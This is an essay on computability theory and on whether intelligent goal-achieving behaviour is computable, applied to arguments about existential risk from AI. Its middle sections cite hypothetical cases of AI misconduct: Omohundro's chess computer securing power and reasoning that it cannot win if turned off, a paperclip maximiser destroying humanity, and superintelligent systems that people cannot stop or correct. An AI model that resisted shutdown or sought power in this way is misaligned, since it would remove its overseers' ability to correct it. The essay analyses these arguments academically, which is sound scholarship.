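# Is intelligent goal-achieving behaviour computable? The premise in AI safety arguments, and what follows if it is false

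## Basic notions of computation and goal-directed behaviour

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical, step-by-step procedure can solve. It dates from the 1930s, before electronic computers, and its best-known result is that no such procedure can solve certain precisely stated problems. Many arguments about advanced AI, including arguments that it could be dangerous, assume that a computer could carry out whatever lets an intelligent being achieve its goals. If part of what people do in pursuing their goals were beyond every mechanical procedure, no computer could do that part, however fast it ran. Logicians, philosophers and physicists have disagreed for decades about whether any part is. Stating the disagreement precisely requires an account of what it means for a machine to compute something, and for an agent, human or artificial,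 to behave in a way that achieves goals.

### Turing machines and computable functions

Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person calculating with pencil and paper. The person sees only a few symbols at a glance, has a limited memory, and writes or erases a symbol before looking elsewhere on the page. A Turing machine has only these abilities. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list, and it scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table of rules specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

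The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a six-rule machine that adds two numbers. Each number appears on the tape as a row of ones, with one extra so that zero is visible, so 3 is written as 1111 and 4 as 11111. A single 0 separates the two numbers, and 0 is also the blank symbol.

| State | Scanned symbol | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
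| B | 1 | 1 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| C | 1 | 1 | left | C |
| C | 0 | 0 | right | D |
| D | 1 | 0 | right | stop |

The machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1. It erases that 1, moves right to the gap, fills the gap with a 1, returns to the left end and erases another 1. To add 3 and 4, it starts with nine ones and ends with eight, which represent 7. No rule is specific to 3 or 4, and the same table adds any two numbers.

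A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. It is computable if some Turing machine, started with any one of the inputs on its tape, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. The definition puts no limit on time or tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Computability is therefore a much weaker requirement than tractability, which requires that the time and memory could be available in practice. If a function is not computable even without these limits, a bigger machine will not help. Turing also argued that his machines can calculate anything a person could by following a fixed procedure, a claim that logicians now call the Church-Turing thesis.

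Each task so far has needed its own machine, but Turing showed that one machine can do the work of all of them. He wrote each machine's table of rules as a string of letters, then turned the letters into digits. A machine that prints 010101… forever, for example, becomes a 47-digit number. The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape. It keeps a record of the imitated machine's state, position and tape, searches the description for the rule that applies, writes the updated record, and repeats. An ordinary computer running software works on the same principle. Given enough time and memory, what it can compute depends on its program, not on how the machine is built.

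A probabilistic Turing machine can toss a fair coin at certain steps and use the result to select which of two rules to follow. The same input can therefore lead to different outputs, each with some probability. The coin adds limited power, because an ordinary machine can calculate these probabilities whenever the probabilistic machine is certain to stop eventually. If the probabilistic machine tosses its coin ten times before it answers, for example, the ordinary machine can work through all 1,024 sequences of heads and tails, note the output of each, and add up the probabilities exactly. If there is no fixed limit on the number of tosses, the ordinary machine can work through longer and longer sequences until it has each probability to any desired accuracy. It calculates only the probabilities and does not reproduce the random tosses. Turing used a similar method in 1936 for machines that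 wait at certain points for an outside operator to make a choice, by having an automatic machine try the possible choices in turn.

### The halting problem and oracles

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. For example, a program might take a number, search upwards from it for twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), and stop when it finds a pair. It stops almost at once if it starts at 10, but if it starts at an enormous number it may run for a very long time, and someone who has watched it run for a year can't tell from that alone whether it will ever find a pair. A solution to the halting problem would be a single program that takes any program and any input, and correctly reports after finitely many steps whether that program would stop on that input.

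No such program exists. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard argument. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. A program is a string of symbols, so a program can take its own text as input. Build a new program around the checker and call it Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. Contrary then enters an endless loop if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs for ever".

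When Contrary is given its own text, it either stops because the checker's verdict was "it runs for ever", or runs for ever because the verdict was "it stops". The verdict is wrong in both cases. Every proposed checker therefore fails on the Contrary built from it.

The theorem excludes only a single program that correctly determines, in every case, whether a program stops. Programmers often prove that particular programs stop, and a checker may be right about many programs while giving no verdict on the others. Logicians call a yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases undecidable when no single program answers it correctly in all of them.

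Once mathematicians know that one question is undecidable, they can use it to prove that others are too, by an argument called a reduction. One example is the question of whether a program will ever print a certain symbol, say a star. Any program can be rewritten to print a star just before it stops and at no other time. A perfect star-checker would then also give a perfect halting-checker, which cannot exist. Turing himself treated the printing question in 1936, but his paper does not use the word "halt", and his machines were meant to run for ever. Hamkins and Nenu trace the halting version to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and its name to Martin Davis in 1958, though they think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

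In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing considered what would follow if a machine had the missing ability. He described a machine with an ordinary table of rules and one special state. When the machine enters that state, a question written on its tape goes to an "oracle", and the answer determines which of two states the machine enters next. Turing's oracle answers a class of questions about whole numbers that no Turing machine can answer in general. He left its nature open, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". How much an oracle adds depends on which questions it answers. The Alignment Forum page *turing machine* gives the example of an oracle that only computes factorials, which adds nothing because an ordinary machine can compute them too, and contrasts it with an oracle that decides halting, which adds a great deal. A machine with a working halting oracle would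 be a hypercomputer, a hypothetical device that computes something no Turing machine can.

Even a hypercomputer of this kind has limits. Turing proved, by the same reasoning as before, that oracle machines cannot answer every question about machines with the same oracle. One can show this by building Contrary again from a checker that may consult the oracle. Turing defined oracle machines but offered no way to build one. The definition lets people say exactly what it would mean for a mind to exceed computation.

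### Behaviour as a function of history

An agent here is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the agent and its environment as taking turns. The environment sends an observation, the agent responds with an action, and so on. This produces a history such as *o*₁ *a*₁ *o*₂ *a*₂ *o*₃, where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The agent's behaviour is a function, written π, from the history so far to the next action.

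A thermostat has a very small π. If the latest reading is "cold", it switches the heating on, and otherwise it switches it off. Many real thermostats have two thresholds, so that the heating comes on below 19 degrees, for example, goes off above 21, and stays as it was in between. At 20 degrees, the next action therefore also depends on the thermostat's last action, which is part of the history.

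For a chess program, the observations are the opponent's moves and the actions are its own. The program needs slightly more information than the current position of the pieces, since a player may not castle with a king that has moved earlier in the game, even if the king has since returned to its square. Some chess programs also vary their openings at random. For these programs, π gives probabilities, such as one half for advancing the king's pawn and one half for advancing the queen's pawn. Such a π is computable if a Turing machine can calculate each probability, for any history, to any desired accuracy.

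Learning fits the same description. Legg and Hutter use a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. A player who keeps count of the results can switch to guessing two if the coins turn out to favour heads strongly enough. The player's guesses change over time, but π can stay the same function throughout, because it gives "one" after some histories and "two" after others.

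An agent's π does not describe how the agent arrives at its actions. A chess program that searches millions of positions and one that looks up every reply in a vast table have the same π if they make the same move after every history. The framework also does not assume that an agent is a computer. Legg and Hutter write that π will be computable when the agent is a machine, but that in general it could be anything, including an incomputable function or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The framework therefore leaves open whether a Turing machine could have the same π as a person.

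### Intelligence as the achievement of goals

Most functions from histories to actions are useless. To pick out the useful ones, Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others and summarised their common features as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They represent goals by including a number, called the reward, with each observation. The reward indicates how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In chess the environment might give a reward for a win, and in the coin game the reward is the money.

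The phrase "a wide range" matters because a system can achieve one goal well and fail at others. A thermostat achieves a goal and a chess program achieves a harder one, but each is good at only one thing, and the chess program cannot play the coin game. A person can handle chess, the coin game and thousands of other situations tolerably well, including many new ones. In what follows, goal-achieving behaviour means the pattern of actions, given what an agent has observed so far, by which it brings about its goals across many environments.

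Legg and Hutter then turn their sentence into a formula, which gives simpler environments more weight and leads to a mathematical definition of a perfect agent. One can accept the sentence without the formula. For example, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence, human or machine, by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting.

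The wording also leaves open whether intelligence is a kind of computation. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes one by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who calls intelligence the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. This makes intelligence computational by definition, so the remaining question is whether the ability also has a non-computational part. A definition that covers the whole ability is more convenient for asking what machines could do.

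Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not mention consciousness. Philosophers have objected to behavioural tests of intelligence on similar grounds. Ned Block imagined a machine that could carry on any conversation by looking up replies in a gigantic table, and John Searle argued that a system could give all the right answers without understanding any of them. Legg and Hutter reply that they want systems that work well, and that understanding, consciousness and emotion matter to them only to the extent that they measurably affect performance. They add that they are not denying that these things exist.

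Their choice suits a question about what machines could do, since two agents with the same π have the same effects in the same surroundings, whatever either of them feels. Consciousness could still matter, because if it allowed people to achieve goals that no computable agent could, the difference would show up in their behaviour. Legg and Hutter likewise say that if feasible machines had an upper limit on their intelligence and humans scored above it, that would prove that humans have an incomputable element. Strictly, this follows only if the limit holds for every computable agent, not just for those that are feasible to run.

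### Computable without being known

A function is computable if some program computes it, even if nobody knows which program that is. For example, let *g*(*n*) be 1 if at least one pair of twin primes lies above *n*, and 0 otherwise. When Hamkins and Nenu wrote in 2024, it was not known whether there are infinitely many twin primes. If there are, *g*(*n*) is always 1, so a program that always prints 1 computes *g*. If there are only finitely many, and the last pair begins with *p*, then a program computes *g* if it prints 1 when *n* is smaller than *p* and 0 otherwise. One of these programs is correct, so *g* is computable, and very easy to compute.

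Until someone settles the question about primes, though, nobody can say which program correctly computes *g*. The search program described earlier cannot settle it in every case, because it can only confirm that a pair exists; if there were none left, it would run forever without producing an answer. Whether a program exists is a separate question from whether it is findable, meaning that people or the training methods they use could arrive at it. Someone may well have already written the correct program for *g* without any way of knowing that it is correct.

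## The premise and its place in arguments about AI risk

The computability premise is the claim that goal-achieving behaviour at or above the human level is computable. In terms of π, this means that at least one computable function from histories to actions achieves goals at least as well as a capable person does, across as wide a range of environments. The premise does not require any actual person's π to be computable. A chess program can beat every human player without choosing the moves any of them would, and a computable agent might likewise run a company as well as people do while making different decisions. To refute the premise, a critic therefore has to show both that people do something incomputable and that the incomputable part gives them an advantage no computable substitute can match.

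### Four claims of rising strength

People who worry about AI usually believe something stronger than the computability premise. It helps to separate four claims:

1. The behaviour is computable.
2. It is also tractable, so a computer that could be available in practice could run a program for it.
3. Such a program is also findable, so people or their training methods could arrive at it.
4. People will in fact find it before long.

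Each claim includes the ones above it. Good evidence that people will soon find the program is therefore also evidence that the behaviour is computable, and a proof that it is not computable would refute all four. But none of the claims follows from the one above it.

Perfect chess, for example, is computable but may not be tractable. Every game ends under the modern rules, so a program could work through every possible continuation and choose a move that secures the best result the player can force. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 80 moves in a game, counting both sides, there are about 10¹¹⁸ continuations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. There may be an undiscovered shortcut for chess, but there is none for printing a row of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ones. Although that program is easy to write, no computer that anyone could build would finish running it.

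A program can also be easy to run but impossible to find. Suppose a spy encrypts a message by shifting each letter its own random number of places along the alphabet, burns the only list of the shifts, and dies. There is a one-line program that would print the original message instantly. But every other message of the same length would produce the same encrypted text under some list of shifts, so a person who happened to write the right program could not tell that it was right. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers the similar possibility that designers cannot reach some kinds of intelligence, either by gradual improvement or by jumping to a promising design quite different from the current one, though he expects these methods to get far beyond ordinary human abilities.

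Finally, something that can be found may still take a long time to find. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, and Ada Lovelace published a program for it in 1843, but about a century passed before anyone had a working general-purpose computer. People may also stop looking. Chalmers allows for this by qualifying his predictions with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a lack of interest and a deliberate effort at prevention.

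### Where arguments about AI risk use these claims

Many writers argue that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Their arguments differ, but a fairly complete version has these steps.

| Step | Claim it relies on |
|---|---|
| Some computable behaviour achieves goals at least as well as people do, and some does so far better. | Computable |
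| Computers that people could build could run a program for such behaviour, fast enough to act in the world. | Tractable |
| People, or the training methods they use, could arrive at such a program. | Findable |
| Unless something stops them, people will find it before long and run it. | Found before long |
| The resulting system could have goals that conflict with human survival or freedom. | None of the four |
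| People could not reliably stop or correct the system. | None directly, but it matters how far above the human level the behaviour is |
| AI therefore poses an existential risk, and the danger may not be far off. | All four |

Few authors write out all of these steps. The philosopher Richard Chappell comes close to stating the computability premise in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He claims that it is "just a matter of time" until humanity develops artificial superintelligence, and gives as one reason that "There's no in-principle barrier to such technology." If the behaviour were incomputable, that would be such a barrier, at least for AI that runs on computers, and so would a physical limit that made the computation too large. It is less clear that a lack of findability would count, because nothing in principle prevents someone from printing the dead spy's message,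 even though there is no method for finding it.

"Just a matter of time" is a much stronger claim than "no in-principle barrier", but Chappell's argument does not need a claim that strong. He holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that this is enough to justify precautions, given the stakes. Someone can doubt the computability premise and still accept that figure. For example, if the premise has a 50% chance of being true, and superintelligence within five years has a 2% chance if it is true, the overall chance is still 1%.

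Other versions leave the premise unstated. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, citing the speed of recent progress and the abilities of current AI systems. He argues separately that if people can build such AI, they will, because of incentives and coordination problems. His evidence bears directly on what people could build by a certain date, so he does not need a theory of what is computable. But his argument still requires the premise to be true if the AI is to run on computers. If disempowering humanity required an incomputable ability, progress would stop short of it, however fast it had been.

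Katja Grace's (2022) outline of the usual argument, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins "If superhuman AI systems are built". The rest concerns what such systems would be like, for example whether they would pursue goals. If the computability premise were false, these conditional claims might all remain true but might never apply to anything.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy organisation that warns about superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. One reason it gives is that an AI can sometimes be given ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, which is easier than expanding the human birth canal to make room for bigger brains. This reasoning assumes that more computation is enough to go beyond the human level. More chips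 would speed up a slow computable task, but they would not help with an incomputable one.

### The two-premise argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system could therefore have a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, and could destroy humanity in pursuing it. In this version, the phrase "a realistic prospect" covers all four claims about computability, tractability and discovery.

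Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that they can't be combined, because each uses a different sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities and more, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They then consider using the same sense in both premises. If both concern general intelligence, the system should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people can, so it might abandon the goal of making paperclips. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is not clear why the system would be dangerous. Go programs are already superhuman in this sense, and they have no information about the world beyond the board.

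Defenders of the standard argument reply that a system with a narrow goal, such as winning a game, would consider things outside the game if it were clever enough. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it could win more games with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon answer that a system able to consider such things has general intelligence, and they see no reason why it should not also consider the goal itself. They ask why an advanced Go program should be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

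The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could reflect on its goal, but its only standard for deciding whether another goal was better would be its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to devote itself to ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice would produce, and would nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

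Häggström answers the claim that the Go program cannot have certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a statement and concluding that it is true. An intelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence keeps it from concluding that it is. Likewise, a system that values only winning at Go can consider whether killing all humans would be bad in itself, and the answer is no if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins".

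Häggström concedes that his reply fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent who knows them will act on them. He is sceptical, but thinks the possibility should lower one's estimate of the risk somewhat. It does not remove the risk, partly because the objective moral truth might not favour human survival.

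The dispute affects how far the computability premise supports the argument. Goal-achieving behaviour is close to what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence, which they illustrate with Legg and Hutter's definition. If Müller and Cannon were right that only a different kind of intelligence could be dangerous, the premise would not support the singularity claim. Häggström has the better case here, since everything Omohundro's chess computer does outside the game is a means of winning it. If reflecting on goals changes how a system acts, that change is already part of its π. But Müller and Cannon also raise the harder problem of how any program could work out what is relevant in situations more complex than a chessboard. If people can do this only by incomputable means, the premise is false. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend a conclusion of this kind.

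### The emulation argument

Chalmers's paper gives more explicit support for the prospect of human-level AI. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and argues that AI will lead to systems more intelligent than any human, and then to systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. By "before long" he means within centuries. In 2010 he thought it would be surprising to see human-level AI within three decades, but more likely than not that it would arrive before 2100. He gives two arguments that it will arrive at all. The emulation argument runs as follows:

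1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact lawfully. Chalmers points out that every organ other than the brain appears to be a machine. He bases the second step on the claim that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, so any machine could be emulated by simulating its smallest parts. He adds that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological systems. Emulation means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The third step follows if behaving roughly as a human does is enough to count as AI. An emulation need not make the same choices as the original person, as long as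 it chooses about as well.

In his *Introduction* to a journal symposium on the paper, Uziel Awret (2012) describes how several commentators rejected the argument. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied both that the brain is a machine of the relevant kind and that anyone will emulate it. Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics, held that the brain is inseparable from its surroundings. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that one could simulate the body and surroundings too, or give the AI a robot body in the real world.

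According to Awret, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers treats this as an objection about complexity and answers it by allowing more time. He suggests that people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections well by 2100, and allows another century for the remaining structure of the brain and one more for the body and environment. He admits that these figures are not science. Allowing more time is a reasonable reply to the worry that the brain is too complicated to emulate soon, but it does not help if the brain contains a process that no computer can simulate closely enough.

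Even a perfect emulation would reach only the human level. Chalmers notes that simulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent, so going further would require faster hardware, many emulations working together, changes to the emulated brain, or a different method such as machine learning. The philosopher and logician Selmer Bringsjord objects that a Turing machine can never create something that computes more than a Turing machine can, and that ordinary AI therefore could not lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replies that a superintelligence need not compute anything that Turing machines cannot. He argues that if Turing machines can match humans, they can match the whole range of intelligence from mice to Einstein, and there is no reason to think that Einstein is near the limit of what they can match.

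### The evolution argument

Chalmers's other argument is shorter. With a qualification that he adds to make it clearer, it runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did so, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without having any intelligence or foresight itself. People have both, so Chalmers expects them to be able to produce it much faster. He accepts that one can resist the argument by claiming that evolution had outside help, needed a history too complex for people to repeat, or was extraordinarily lucky.

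Luck is a particular problem because of a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in their commentary. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in a billion suitable planets, anyone who asks how it evolved will live on a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth therefore doesn't by itself show that intelligence evolves easily. Signs that it evolved more than once on Earth, for example in octopuses, are better evidence, since observers could have existed even if it had evolved only once. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to arguments that intelligence evolves easily, but he considered the doubts about luck and complexity serious enough to make the evolution argument secondary to the emulation argument.

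### From a mechanical process to a computer

Neither argument includes a claim about Turing machines, and the step from "a mechanical process produced intelligence" to "a computer could produce it" needs further support. A process can follow exact laws without being computable. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered and a particle moves once a second. In second n, it moves left if program n would eventually stop, and right if program n would run for ever. The particle follows a deterministic law, but no program can correctly predict all of its moves, because that program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

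Nobody has found a particle like this. But if brains contained one and made good use of it, evolution would still have produced intelligence mechanically, and it would not follow that a computer could do the same. The physicist Roger Penrose similarly thinks that the brain follows physical laws, but that some of its quantum processes are not computable.

The evolution argument therefore shows at most that physical processes can produce intelligence. Establishing the computability premise also requires the assumption that a computer can simulate the relevant processes closely enough, as the physical Church-Turing thesis implies. The emulation argument already includes an assumption of this kind in its second step. Chalmers does not need such an assumption for his own conclusion, because he allows that AI need not be computational.

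Given that assumption, the two arguments have different strengths. Emulation makes the program comparatively easy to find, because people would copy a design that already exists. But it depends heavily on tractability, since the simulation must include as much detail as the behaviour requires. Artificial evolution could avoid most of that detail. Chalmers points out that it only needs a process similar enough to natural evolution to produce an intelligent system, perhaps by a quite different route, and does not have to repeat hundreds of millions of years of natural history. But it must find a design, and if natural evolution was very lucky, a search of about the same quality would probably fail.

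### Behaviour without consciousness or understanding

Some well-known arguments against AI are not about the computability premise. In 1980, John Searle distinguished between weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying and simulating minds, and strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program would literally understand things and have other mental states. He objected only to strong AI. In his main example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives notes in Chinese, and follows a rulebook that tells him which symbols to send back. People outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that the man does not understand Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules would not either.

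Suppose the notes come from merchants, and the rulebook is good enough for the man to buy a shipload of tea below the market price by following it. He does not know that the notes are about tea or that he has bought anything, but the tea still arrives. If a machine following the same rulebook replaced him, the room would send out the same replies, although on Searle's view it would no longer contain any understanding or consciousness.

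The man in the room is doing what Turing's person with pencil and paper did, so a Turing machine could do it too. Searle therefore assumes, at least for the sake of argument, that computation can produce the right behaviour. His critics often reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese even though the man does not. Whichever side is right, a computable procedure could achieve the goal of buying cheap tea.

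Writers on AI risk usually set the issue aside for this reason. Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom as calling his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. They also quote his note that whether a machine could have what Searle would call true intentionality seems irrelevant to his concerns. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as the merchants' thoughts are about tea. Chalmers likewise stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour alone, and observes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

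Some people do not accept that consciousness can be set aside. Greenfield, in Awret's account, considers it crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. For this to count against the premise, she would have to show that wise people achieve something no computable agent could. This could be true if a non-physical mind influenced the brain in a way no machine could imitate. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it has this kind of influence. He also thinks that even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, there is little reason to believe a machine could not emulate its role, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled. Penrose challenges the premise more directly. He holds that conscious understanding is not computable and that it affects what people can do, above all in mathematics.

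## The Church-Turing thesis and its physical versions

Writers often use the Church-Turing thesis to argue from "the brain is a machine" to "a computer could do what the brain does". At least three claims go by that name. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward the first in 1936. It concerns people who calculate with pencil and paper, and the evidence for it is very good. A much later version, the physical Church-Turing thesis, says that a computer can simulate every process in nature, including those in brains. The extended Church-Turing thesis adds that the simulation is efficient. Evidence for the 1936 claim does not automatically support the later ones.

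### The original thesis

Church and Turing asked whether logic has a systematic method for deciding whether any given formula is provable. To show that there is none, they needed an exact account of what counts as a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error, a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could work out by such a method.

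Nobody has found a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis, although several logicians have tried. Other definitions of calculation have also turned out to cover exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. Church used a system of repeated substitutions, and Emil Post imagined a worker who marks and erases strokes in a row of boxes. This agreement is impressive, but everyone could have made the same mistake. In 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function that is not primitive recursive. Before then, one might have hoped that the primitive recursive functions included everything a person could calculate.

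Turing's argument is more direct. According to Church's student Stephen Kleene, it convinced Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's version unsatisfactory. Turing's person with pencil and paper can see only a few symbols at a glance, shift their gaze only a limited distance at a time, and tell apart only finitely many symbols. Only finitely many of the person's states of mind matter to the calculation. A machine with the same limits can copy each of the person's steps, and an ordinary Turing machine can copy that machine by moving one square at a time.

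Turing argued that a written note could replace a person's state of mind during a calculation, in answer to the suspicion that a state of mind contains something no machine has. Suppose a clerk goes to lunch halfway through a calculation and leaves a colleague a note explaining what to do next and how to write the note for the step after that. If colleagues can finish the calculation in this way, it required nothing from the clerk's mind beyond what such notes can contain.

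The argument depends on Turing's description of what people do when they calculate. Gödel later complained that it ignores how the mind keeps developing, so that the number of its states might grow without limit. Turing did not think anyone could prove the thesis, and he placed a closely related claim "between a theorem and a definition". Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, agree that no one can prove the thesis, but consider the arguments for it more than sufficient to establish it.

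### Why the thesis does not apply to brains

The original thesis applies only to fixed procedures that require no insight. As far as anyone knows, a merchant haggling over a shipload of tea is not following such a procedure, so the thesis does not apply to her, or to most of what people do to pursue their goals. Turing was aware of this. In 1948 he distinguished discipline, the ability to follow instructions, from initiative, and wrote that discipline "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He hoped to find out what initiative consists of and copy it in machines, but he did not claim that his thesis had already shown this to be possible.

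The philosopher Jack Copeland coined the name "Church-Turing fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that the Church-Turing thesis implies that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines several versions of it. For example, Patricia and Paul Churchland wrote that a standard computer with enough memory and time can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". But the halting problem has a clear rule, to answer "yes" if the program stops and "no" if it doesn't, and no computer can follow it in every case. Even Searle (2002), who is known for his Chinese room argument against AI, thinks that "it follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations. But he assumes that the brain can be precisely described as a set of steps, which is the point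 in dispute.

The mistake is easy to make. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a post on the Brains Blog, Piccinini describes his astonishment at finding the fallacy in his own entry on artificial intelligence in a new encyclopedia.

The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has an entry that treats the original and physical claims as the same. *Church-Turing thesis* (Sevilla Molina and Rogstad, 2016) first states that every effectively computable function is Turing-computable, which is the standard wording of the original thesis. It then explains this as a claim about every function that "can be computed by physical means", with the footnote "So no hypercomputers". As evidence, it cites the agreement between Turing's definition and Church's. That agreement is evidence about what people can calculate by rote, but it can't rule out a physical device that does more, because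 Church and Turing did not survey everything that physical objects can do.

### The physical and extended theses

Robin Gandy, Turing's student, was perhaps the first to separate the two claims clearly. In 1980 he considered machines that work in distinct steps, without chance. He assumed, among other things, that their parts have a minimum size and that signals between them have a maximum speed, and from this he proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever such a machine does. The proof covers machines in which any number of parts change at once, whereas Turing's argument was about a person who writes one symbol at a time. It does not cover machines whose quantities vary continuously. Gandy also pointed out that the conclusion fails for some imaginary machines in Newtonian physics, which sets no upper limit on speed.

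In 1985 the physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch independently proposed theses about physical systems in general. Deutsch's version required perfect simulation. He noted that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a system whose quantities vary continuously. A pendulum in classical physics, for example, can hang at any angle, and there are more possible angles than programs to compute them. Copeland and Shagrir therefore give a more modest version, the physical Church-Turing thesis, on which a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The thesis is a hypothesis about the laws of nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question.

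Under the extended Church-Turing thesis, the time a computer needs to simulate a process grows no faster than some fixed power of the time the process itself takes. If the power is two, for example, the computer needs about a million steps to simulate a process that takes a thousand. The thesis would be false if some device needed only a thousand steps to solve a problem that took every ordinary computer 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and the gap kept widening in this way for larger problems.

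Quantum computers may be devices of this kind. Describing the joint state of a quantum computer's *n* qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 qubits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a Turing machine has unlimited memory, so it can write down all the numbers and calculate the probability of each result. A Turing machine can therefore compute anything a quantum computer can, so quantum computers are not counterexamples to the physical thesis.

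The extended thesis faces a stronger challenge. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for finding the prime factors of large numbers in polynomial time. The best known methods for ordinary computers are much slower, though nobody has proved that a fast one does not exist. According to Copeland and Shagrir, some computer scientists also object that Shor's method relies on a physically unreasonable machine. Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Strong Church Turing thesis*, reports that most people who have considered the extended thesis believe it is wrong, mainly because of quantum computing.

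If brains used quantum effects to think faster, emulating them on ordinary computers might be intractable. Sevilla Molina raises this possibility in a note but suspects that brains don't use such effects, and a comment beside the note argues that delicate quantum states in the brain break down extremely quickly. Even if brains did use them, their behaviour would still be computable, and people might be able to run the emulation on a quantum computer.

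### The argument from physics

With the physical thesis in hand, there is a short argument that does not commit the Church-Turing fallacy:

1. Human behaviour results from physical processes in the brain and body.
2. A computer can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy.
3. So a computer can simulate the processes that produce human behaviour.

If the simulation is accurate enough to achieve goals about as well as a person does, the computability premise is true, at least for human-level behaviour.

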